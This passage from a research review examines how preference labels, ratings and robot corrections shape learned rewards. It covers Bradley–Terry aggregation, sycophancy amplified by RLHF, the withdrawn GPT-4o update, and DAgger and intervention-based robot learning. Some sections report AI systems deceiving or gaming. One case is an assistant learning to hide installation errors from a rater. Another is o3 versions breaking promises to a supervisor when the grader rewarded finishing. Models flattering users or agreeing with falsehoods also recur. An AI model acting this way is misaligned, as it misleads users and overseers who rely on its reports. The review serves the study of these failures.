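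Engineers can also ask people directly how strong their preferences are, using ratings or graded comparisons. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published studies favour comparisons over ratings. People use rating scales inconsistently, and many good items get the top score. But ratings take less effort, so the researchers combined the two by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of middling quality, whose score the model also learns.

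The test used simulated data about 100 items. In the basic setting, mixing ratings and comparisons gave no advantage, and comparisons alone did slightly better. The mixture helped when getting the top items right mattered most, and when the system used cheap ratings to decide which items to compare. In the most favourable case, where a comparison cost eight times as much as a rating, the correlation with the true scores was about 0.6 with either kind alone and over 0.9 with the mixture. Any split that gave each kind at least 10% of the budget worked about equally well.

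That case used a very large budget. An even split would provide 50,000 ratings, or 500 per item, and the simulation treated them all as independent. Graded comparisons also needed a much smaller budget than binary ones to reach similar accuracy, though real people's grades may be noisier than simulated ones.

### Who held the preference

Leaving out the strength of preferences becomes a bigger problem when labels come from many people. Suppose 60% of people slightly prefer answer A, getting a utility, or benefit, of 1 from A and 0 from B. The other 40% strongly prefer B, getting 10 from B and 0 from A. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, the Bradley–Terry model scores A above B by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, even though the average utility is 0.6 for A and 4.0 for B.

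The averages are meaningful only if we can compare utilities between people, so that a point means the same to everyone. The labels can't establish this, and economists have long disputed whether anything can. Even if we grant it, we can't recover the averages from the labels. The labels would be the same if the minority valued B at only 1.1, but A would then have the higher average, 0.6 against 0.44. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that no deterministic method that uses only comparisons can always rank options by average utility.

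Here too, mistakes make the labels partly reflect how strong the preferences are. If everyone errs as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts at β = 1, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always picks B. B then wins 56% of comparisons, and its fitted reward is 0.25 higher than A's. But because the minority already picks B almost every time, its preference could be ten times stronger without changing the result.

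Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They prove that if every pair is equally likely to appear, a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. With two options this is a majority vote, but a third option can change the winner. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C every time. B therefore ranks first, with an average of 70% to A's 60%, even though most people prefer A.

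| Answer | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although most people prefer A to either alternative. That majority could make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Raters who know how a company will use their labels therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

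The vote and the average often rank options in the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this happens if, roughly, opinions vary independently and in the same way for every option. The rankings can differ when one option matters far more to some people than to others. In their example, a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves the majority a little reading but deprives poorer students of information they need to afford college. Average utility can also give too much power to a small group with extreme preferences, so Siththaranjan and colleagues don't conclude that it is always better.

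Hidden context can also come from the instructions given to raters. In a public dataset from Anthropic, raters chose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer instead of one number. The text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two sets combined. The drop shows that something unrecorded, outside the text, affected the choices.

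A developer who knows that opinions vary still has to decide what to do about it. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, treat disagreement as a real spread of satisfaction and choose among a model's answers with an average that gives dissatisfied people more weight. If R is a person's satisfaction and c sets the degree of caution, an answer's value is

$$V = -\frac{1}{c}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-cR}\right]$$

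In the two-answer example, B wins at c = 1, by 0.51 to 0.48, but A wins at c = 2, by 0.37 to 0.26, even though the people and their utilities are the same. In tests on standard benchmarks, the method reduced disagreement while keeping average quality competitive. It needs either several ratings of each answer or an estimate of disagreement based on how a reward model's scores vary.

### What the rater could not see

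A rater may judge a result without seeing how the system produced it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can hide error messages, so when the log has no record of an installation, the rater doesn't know whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

Suppose a rater values a skipped installation at 0, a failure with a visible error at −2 and a hidden failure at −3. If she thinks a silent log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure and otherwise means the installation was skipped, she values it at −0.6 on average. She therefore prefers it to the visible error, and training on her labels teaches the assistant to hide errors. She would prefer the visible error only if she thought more than two-thirds of silent logs hid a failure.

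In general, RLHF in this setting learns the value that the rater expects after seeing the evidence. If G(s′) is the true value of a possible course of events s′, and B is the probability she gives it after observing O(s), the learned value of what really happened, s, is

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s' \mid O(s)\big)\, G(s')$$

Lang and colleagues prove that a policy that looks best to the rater, but isn't truly best, must have at least one of two faults when compared with a truly best policy that looks worse. One is deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better partly because the rater overestimates it more. The other is overjustification, where the rater underestimates the policy less but it performs worse overall. For example, a sceptical rater may take a silent log to mean that nothing happened, so the assistant learns to print long logs that she would rather not read. The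 theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence, but it doesn't assume any intention to deceive. The problem also affects direct preference optimisation.

A correct model of the rater's beliefs helps the learner, but not always. In four simulated tests where standard RLHF failed, a learner with such a model found the best policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has turned off error messages. The learner can infer only an average of the two cases' values from the labels, so it can't tell that the rater dislikes one of them.

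When the labels contain enough information, small errors in the model of the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. But beliefs differ between raters, and nobody has a reliable way to measure them in complex tasks. Lang and colleagues suggest adding some expensive evaluations in which the rater sees everything, or letting her question the system about what it did.

The rater can also see more than the learner does. For *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,858 votes from people who had used two AI-built websites for at least a minute. An AI judge given only the code predicted 65.6% of the votes. Adding a screenshot raised this to 67.6%, and adding a record of another AI agent using the sites raised it to 69.1%. A second AI judge showed no clear improvement. This suggests that some of what decided the votes was visible only to someone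 using the sites.

### Whether the two outputs were comparable

The Bradley–Terry model gives every output a number, so one of any two outputs must be better, or they must be equal. People don't always see them that way. Suppose the person watching the robot can't choose between a path that splashes coffee on the desk and a dry path that takes a minute longer. If she considers them equally good, she should prefer the dry path once it is made one second faster. If she still can't choose, she didn't consider them equal, and no pair of scores describes her view. A forced choice hides this because she has to click on one of them.

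Some studies let people decline to choose, then discard those responses. Knox and colleagues offered both "same" and "can't tell", and left "can't tell" out of their analysis. Chi and colleagues removed all ties. This makes the remaining labels cleaner, but it removes cases where people found no winner from the training data.

Groups can also have preferences that no ranking fits. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair, as it would for three answers that nobody could tell apart.

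## How does the missing information show in what models learn to do?

If a reward model mistakes a preference for detours for a preference for slowness, a robot trained on it will learn to move slowly. Chatbots similarly learn to agree with users who are wrong, and to guess what an ambiguous request means when they should ask. These behaviours may arise because preference labels record which option a person chose but not why, so the reward model credits the wrong feature. They may also come from optimisation itself, because every learned score has errors, and a policy trained to maximise the score will exploit them however detailed the feedback was. Richer feedback should help with the first problem but may do little about the second.

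### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user states something false, and raters choose an answer that agrees with her over one that corrects her 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model this gives a score gap of 0.41, as with the 60–40 split earlier. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace what happens next. Given standard RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model, the best policy for a score r is

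$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{k\,r(y)}$$

π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, and k is larger when training puts more weight on the score. If all agreeing answers share one score and all correcting answers share another, raising k by 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The table shows how often the model then agrees with the false statement.

| Starting point | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
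|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model agrees 20% of the time, raters choose agreement 60% | 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| Model agrees 1% of the time, raters choose agreement 60% | 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| Model agrees 20% of the time, raters choose agreement 40% | 20% | 14% | 3% | 0.4% |

Strong optimisation turns the mild bias in the top row into near-constant agreement. But it removes agreement just as thoroughly when raters lean the other way, so it amplifies a bias that is already in the scores. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version for any trait. If g is 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the rest, training changes the trait's frequency by

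$$\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(g,\; e^{k r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\big[e^{k r}\big]}$$

Roughly, a trait spreads if the original model's answers that have it tend to score higher, whatever the raters' reasons were.

When k is small, the direction depends on the average log-odds of raters' choices between agreeing and correcting answers, so a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. If raters favour agreement 55 to 45 on nine pairs out of ten but favour correction 95 to 5 on the tenth, the learned scores will favour correction on average. When k is large, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction again.

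Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with a user who is wrong. They used factual questions on which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As the theory predicts, generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others.

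### Agreement with the user

Researchers call this habit sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Tentatively suggesting a wrong answer lowered Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27%.

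To test whether preference labels encouraged this, they had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data in terms of 23 features, then predicted raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also raised that chance.

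The newest measurements suggest that the bias is small on average and depends heavily on the dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. They had a language model grade answers in three preference datasets for how agreeable they were, and judge whether each user's claim was valid. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the chosen answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

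| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The middle column shows how a label that omits the rater's reason could mislead a reward model. Raters may choose an agreeable answer because the user was right, but the reward model can learn from the label that agreement is good in general. The last column is harder to explain this way. The margins for all three datasets come from people's choices alone, yet Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims and Community Alignment's annotators slightly disfavoured it. The difference must come from the raters, their instructions or the answers they saw.

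Shapira and colleagues' result implies that pairwise labels would reduce sycophancy, without carrying any more information, if raters preferred corrections strongly enough. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) therefore goes too far when it attributes sycophancy to the structure of pairwise labels and holds that no amount of preference data can remove it. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) proposes, more modestly, that a single score mixes people's dislike of wrong content with their dislike of social discomfort. Missing reasons could plausibly do harm in this way, but the mechanism has not been tested.

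The main rival explanation is that the raters themselves are biased. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) assumes that a reward model can learn such biases and that optimisation can then amplify them. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may be biased because they prefer answers that seem supportive or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. If a rater truly prefers agreement to accuracy, asking her to explain her choice would reveal this preference but wouldn't change it.

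Preference labels are also limited by what raters know. Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers compare persuasive answers that endorsed a misconception with answers that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. The workers, who couldn't look anything up, usually preferred the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A more detailed feedback form would not have helped them know which answer was true.

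Some sycophancy comes from other stages. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and imitation probably contributed. Reinforcement learning then increased some kinds, such as repeating a user's mistakes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues increased sycophancy in 14 finished models without further training by placing a short profile of the user directly before her message. The rate of inappropriate agreement rose by seven percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so these figures measure sensitivity to a profile, not how often ordinary users encounter sycophancy.

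### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

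A small change in weights can reverse the direction of drift, because the direction depends on the combined score. Suppose the main signal scores unwarranted agreement 0.2 points below correction, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.6 points above. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, agreement still scores 0.04 points below correction overall, but with 30% it scores 0.04 points above.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. In a trial with a small group of users, the company measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and these users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the model.

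The episode is good evidence that a feedback signal can look useful and still push a model in the wrong direction. It is weaker evidence about thin labels. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs data contributed. Thumbs-up clicks are also live, unlike most preference labels, but this didn't protect against flattery here, and it meant that the person who wrote the prompt was also the judge. (Manipulation of users is a more serious risk of training on their reactions.)

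### Length and style

Raters often have good reasons to choose a longer answer, such as a fuller explanation. If longer answers win 70% of comparisons for this reason, a reward model that can detect length but not the quality of the explanation will score them 0.85 points higher. Optimisation then favours longer answers, which are easier to produce by padding than by explaining something well. Length was a fair guide to quality in the original answers, but it stops being one once the policy is optimised for this score.

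Headings, a confident tone and other features of style can gain credit in the same way. Sharma and colleagues' 23 nameable features predicted 71.3% of raters' choices on data held back for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. This doesn't prove that the reward model relies on those features.

Their misconceptions test shows that persuasive presentation can outweigh truth. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive, false answer to a bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. When the correction also explained the user's mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, but still chose the false answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The false answers had an advantage because the researchers had used a related reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

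Engineers can offset a known bias by subtracting a penalty from the score. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement with false statements. In the simple example above, it equals the score gap of 0.41. The same algebra applies to length. Length is easier to control because a program can count words, whereas detecting implicit agreement takes another fallible model. But a length penalty only limits the share of long answers. It doesn't identify which questions need a long answer, and training can still reward traits that tend to accompany length. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty in training, though they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy.

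### Answering when it would be better to ask

A rater who compares single replies may see a complete answer next to a clarifying question, which leaves her with more to do. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that chatbots so often guess what users mean because raters compare replies this way. If ten people ask about "football" and six of them mean American football, an answer about American football can satisfy at most six. Asking which sport they mean could let the model satisfy all ten, but a rater can't see that from the question alone.

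One method extends the conversation by one exchange before a label is assigned. Simulated users who mean different things reply to the model's clarifying question, and the model then answers each of them. The label favors whichever first reply, a question or a direct answer, led to the expected answer for the most users. Direct answers win ties, which discourages needless questions. Across three small language models, training on these labels improved a combined measure of answer completeness and correctness by 4–5% over training on labels based only on the conversation so far. The models also became about 3% more accurate at judging when to ask.

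These labels are still choices between replies without reasons, but they work better because they take account of what happens next. So a label can be inadequate because the judgement is made too early, even when one bit would be enough to record the right judgement.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the idea to several turns. For each possible reply, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation a few times, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

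$$\text{reward}(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{futures after } m}\big[\text{task success} - \text{length penalty} + \text{interactivity}\big]$$

In one case, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. One reply silently assumed that she wanted to remove common words, while another asked about her requirements. A language model judging immediate helpfulness rated the first reply higher, but it led to wrong code, while the second led to code that passed every test. The reward that took the next two or three turns into account was much higher for the reply that asked.

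Wu and colleagues also compared this reward with one that had the same components, including the length penalty, but scored only the current reply. On a document-editing task, the forward-looking reward led to better documents and shorter conversations. This matters for length control because a short reply based on a wrong guess can make the whole conversation longer.

The trained model, based on Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, asked a clarifying question on 53% of ambiguous items in a separate test, up from 16% before training. It also asked more unnecessary questions, answering 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%. In a study of 201 people writing documents, the model saved about 10% of their time and raised their satisfaction by 17.6%. One participant said the untrained version "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another complained that the trained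 model asked for information they had already given.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *UserRL*, where they trained models with simulated users on tasks such as planning trips and guessing hidden rules. How they scored the whole conversation mattered more than how they divided credit between turns. Neither project compared its method with fresh human preference labels, so the results are stronger evidence that looking ahead helps than that ordinary labels do harm.

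### Losing track of the user

Models also do worse when a user reveals what she wants over many turns. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) shows how one early mistake can cause this. If a traveller says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant takes it to mean flights before six, every later suggestion will be wrong, even if the assistant understands all her other requirements. When she rejects a flight, the assistant can't tell from the rejection which earlier inference was wrong.

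The study's method estimates the probability that each inference ruled out what the user wanted, then removes or checks the most suspicious ones. Across four kinds of conversation, it needed 46–79% fewer extra turns to recover than the best alternative tested. The method changes how the conversation is managed and uses no new training labels, so the problem may lie partly in how models store and reuse their own conclusions. The study gives no reason to blame preference labels in particular.

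A model that has learned only to produce good replies may also be poor at predicting how users will respond to them. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, tested this in 11 models by having each answer a question and then write the user's next message. At the default setting, where the model always picks the most likely next word, most of the models almost never wrote a message that reacted to the answer. Models from the Qwen3.5 family usually repeated the original question. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 42% for the smallest Qwen3.5 model to 97% for the largest, but five of the family's eight models produced no genuine follow-ups to those problems.

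The ability wasn't always absent. With more random sampling, one Qwen3.5 model's rate on the maths problems rose from zero to 22%. Training a two-billion-parameter model with CollabLLM's reinforcement learning method raised its rate from 1–2% to 9–10% on two other tests. Training it to imitate successful conversations raised the rate to 46–48%, but its maths accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. Neither kind of training involved writing users' messages, so the gains suggest that learning to collaborate teaches a model something about users. Still, near-zero scores may partly reflect the format, because chatbots normally learn to write only the assistant's side of a conversation.

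### Are thin labels or optimisation to blame?

The best evidence that optimisation itself causes problems comes from a setting without preference labels. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on invented documents describing what OpenAI's automated code grader rewards and what the company's leadership wants. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks and leadership wanted honesty; the other set swapped the two.

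The researchers then gave the models a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader also grew on harmless coding style choices, though the trend was weaker on some tests. This supports the view that reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue whatever its grader rewards. It doesn't show whether thin labels cause sycophancy, because a model can learn sycophancy without any notion of a grader.

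Detailed criteria don't prevent the problem either, and can contribute to it, even though a rubric contains far more information than a preference label. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with a language model as judge, using written rubrics for values such as supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, they compared a rubric that emphasised the value with one that emphasised its opposite. The gap in inappropriate agreement grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 points after 1,000. The researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to encourage sycophancy, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

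Yet optimisation alone doesn't explain sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues told a model to endorse misconceptions, generated 4,096 answers to each one, and kept the one a reward model scored highest. On the hardest misconceptions, the selected answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time with Claude 2's reward model, but only about 25% of the time with an ideal judge that always preferred the truth. The amount of optimisation was the same, so the difference came from errors in the score. Adding a user's request for truthful answers to the text that the reward model scored also reduced sycophancy. So, despite learning from bare choices, the reward model had learned more about truthfulness than its usual scores reflected.

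To isolate the effect of thin labels, researchers would need the same people to judge the same answers with and without giving reasons, and then train otherwise identical models on each set of judgements. Zhang and colleagues come closest, since they kept the label a simple choice and changed only how much of the conversation it reflected. But their users were simulated, and their factual questions have known answers. Flattery is a harder case, because raters may not notice its influence, and some who do may still prefer the flattering answer.

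## What does correcting a robot while it acts teach it?

A demonstration shows a robot how a person performs a task, but not how to recover from the robot's own mistakes. If a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee drifts away from every path it was shown, it has no example of what to do next. Corrections made while the robot is acting can fill this gap because they address situations its own policy led to. They can also reveal what the person wants and roughly when the robot went wrong.

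### How small errors compound

Plain imitation trains a policy to predict what the person did in each situation in the demonstrations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why a policy can do this well and still fail at the task. Suppose it picks a wrong action 1% of the time in those situations, and the task takes 100 steps. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, it would make about one per run. But the first mistake can put the robot in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, where it may get every later step wrong too.

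Let T be the number of steps, ε the error rate on the demonstrations, and J the expected total cost of a run, with each step costing at most one point. If π is the learned policy and π* is the expert's, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

In this example T²ε is 100. A run of 100 steps can't cost more than that anyway, so the bound guarantees nothing.

This is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a program that predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. One slip makes all later outputs wrong until a second slip cancels it. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, their formula gives about 29 mistakes per run.

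### Labelling the situations the learner reaches

The solution that Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. An expert performs the task, and a policy learns to imitate her.
2. The policy attempts the task and records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action she would have taken.
4. A new policy trains on these labels together with all the earlier data.
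5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the engineers keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The first few policies may make mistakes that lead to situations a better policy would never reach, so the expert can share control in early rounds. In Ross and colleagues' tests, which included steering a kart in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.*, letting the expert control only the first round often worked best.

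Their argument for labelling the learner's own situations goes as follows. Imagine that the policy controls the robot for some number of steps and the expert then finishes the run. Now let the policy keep control for one more step. This makes the run worse only if the policy errs on that step, which happens with probability ε, and then by at most u, the extra cost of one wrong action when an expert takes over straight afterwards. Adding up all T steps gives

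$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

With the same numbers, Tε is 1, so the bound on the extra cost is u. If an expert can correct a mistake within three steps, u is about 3. If one wrong action spills the coffee and ruins the rest of the run, u can be as large as 100. The new bound is then no better than the old one, so DAgger's advantage depends on mistakes being recoverable.

The two bounds also define ε differently. In the second, ε is the error rate in situations the policy itself reaches, which may well be higher than 1% because some of those situations are strange. DAgger's guarantee uses the average error of the best single policy on all the data collected. It also assumes unlimited sample runs in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, and a strongly convex training objective (roughly, one that is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). Training objectives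 for neural networks generally aren't strongly convex. Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee applies to at least one policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last.

DAgger is on-policy but needs very little interaction, because the expert could label a recording the next day without the robot ever responding to her. Its better bound comes entirely from which situations she labels.

### Letting the person decide when to take over

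Labelling every step is awkward on a real robot because the person has to specify exactly how she would have moved a joystick at each instant of a run she wasn't controlling. In a human-gated version called HG-DAgger, she watches the robot, takes control when it is doing badly and then hands control back. The policy then learns to imitate what she did.

Intervening only when needed takes less effort than labeling the whole run, and it concentrates the supervisor's labels on mistakes that she thinks matter. But the robot gets no labels for the parts of the run where she doesn't intervene. Each intervention starts in a situation that the robot's policy produced, but her actions then determine which situations come next, so the longer it lasts, the more it resembles an ordinary demonstration. DAgger's guarantee assumes labels throughout the run, so it doesn't carry over directly.

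### How a robot learns from a push

Besides imitating a correction, a robot can treat the person's push as evidence about the reward. Losey and colleagues do this, extending work that Bajcsy and colleagues published in 2017. Their reward is the usual weighted sum of features minus a penalty for the person's effort, because she would rather not have to push.

A push happens at one moment, whereas the robot needs to compare whole paths. It therefore spreads the push along its planned path, which bends smoothly around the point of contact, and treats the bent path as closer to what she wants. If θ is the list of weights, Φ adds up each feature along a path and α sets the learning speed, the update is

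$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\text{bent path}) - \Phi(\text{planned path})\big]$$

Suppose a push raises the path's score for distance from the laptop by 0.3 but tilts the cup, which lowers its score for staying upright by 0.1. With α = 1, the weight on distance rises by 0.3 and the weight on staying upright falls by 0.1. The robot replans the rest of its movement with these weights, so it keeps further from the laptop but gives less priority to keeping the cup upright. Losey and colleagues reduce this unintended learning by updating only the feature that best matches the correction, in this case distance.

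A robot that has changed its weights will avoid both this laptop and the next one, while a robot that only bent its path would go straight over the next one. In simulations, learning from pushes worked better than bending the path or simply yielding to the force, and almost as well as a fuller calculation done offline. Losey and colleagues also gave people a seven-jointed arm that started with the wrong objective. The participants taught it during the task and preferred it to an arm that didn't learn. But the method can only adjust features that engineers have listed in advance. If nobody included the laptop, the robot will attribute the push to something else.

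It also treats each push separately. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) notes that such methods compare each correction with the robot's previous behaviour and ignore how the corrections relate to one another. Other methods wait until the person has finished and learn only from the final path. The paper's method instead learns from the whole sequence, which matters when a second push partly undoes the first.

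### What the moment of takeover reveals

The timing of an intervention is informative too. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) use the moment when a person takes over to identify the circumstances that prompted the takeover. The steps just before the takeover are evidence of what the robot was doing wrong, and the person's movements afterwards show a better way to continue.

This still leaves the reason unclear. If she takes over as a mug approaches a coffee machine and then lifts it, she may have objected to its height, its tilt or its distance from the machine. So in Bahety and colleagues' system, she also describes the correction in words. A model that handles images and text uses all of this to propose a rule. The rule's main parts are a condition for when it applies, such as while the robot is placing the mug, and a quantity to keep low, such as how far the mug tilts.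 The system checks the rule against every intervention of the same type.

The timing of the takeovers then determines how large the cost must be before the system steps in. The system calculates the cost at each step shortly before the recorded takeovers and uses the lowest value it finds while the condition holds as the threshold, so the rule would have triggered before every takeover. But this stretch may include moments when nothing was wrong yet, which would make the rule too sensitive.

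The robot's original policy doesn't change. It proposes several movements, and the system picks the one with the best predicted score. With five to eight corrections per task, the system averaged 61.0% progress on real-world tasks, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. The experiment combined timing, movement and words, so it doesn't show how much the timing contributed.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats a human takeover as a judgement on what the robot has just done. Training ranks up to ten of the robot's actions before the takeover below a reference action learned from successful human experience. Each intervention produces up to ten comparisons without anyone labelling preferences. Across five tasks, the robot reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of active training and finished at between 91.7% and 100%.

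The robot acts ten times a second, so those ten actions cover about one second. This is a rough way to locate the robot's mistake, because a careful person may take over before the robot has done anything wrong, and a slow one may react several seconds after the mistake.

### How much do the corrections themselves contribute?

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly than most in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, HIL-SERL, starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and an image classifier that recognises success and provides the reward. The robot then practises while a person with a 3D mouse takes over when it gets stuck or is about to go wrong.

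The system keeps one store of human actions and another of everything that happens in training. Corrections go into both, while the robot's own actions go only into the second. Each training step draws equally from the two, so the person's relatively few actions have a large influence.

The robots reached 100% success on every task, including inserting a memory card and fitting a timing belt, usually after one to two and a half hours of training. Policies trained by imitation averaged 49.7%. Most of these used HG-DAgger with the same number of runs and a similar number of interventions, so the gap mainly reflects the advantage of reinforcement learning over imitation when both use corrections. To test the effect of the corrections, the researchers removed them on three tasks and provided 200 demonstrations instead. The table gives the success rates.

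| Training | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of 200 demonstrations | 12% | 35% | 46% |
| Imitation with corrections (HG-DAgger) | 29% | 41% | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Corrections took the robot from complete failure to complete success on the dashboard task, even though the version trained without them had about ten times as many demonstrations. They made no difference to flipping, a fast movement during which it is hard to intervene. On the two assembly tasks, which require constant small adjustments, the robot needed both the corrections and its own practice.

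Luo, Xu and colleagues found that human interventions fell to zero by the end of training on the tasks they tracked. They advise against repeatedly taking over for long stretches and finishing the task for the robot. The robot then overestimates its chances of succeeding from a bad situation, because those successes depended on the person.

The next year, the company Physical Intelligence applied corrections to a much larger model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their method, RECAP, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert interventions:

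1. The robot attempts the task, sometimes with an expert ready to take over, and people label each attempt a success or a failure.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. The system compares predictions before and after each short series of actions. If the value function expected 60 more steps and expects 40 after the next ten, those actions saved ten steps.
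4. The system labels actions that gain enough as positive and the rest as negative. It always labels human corrections positive.
5. The policy trains on all the actions, with the label as part of its input. In use, it gets the "positive" label, which prompts it to act as it did in the better examples.

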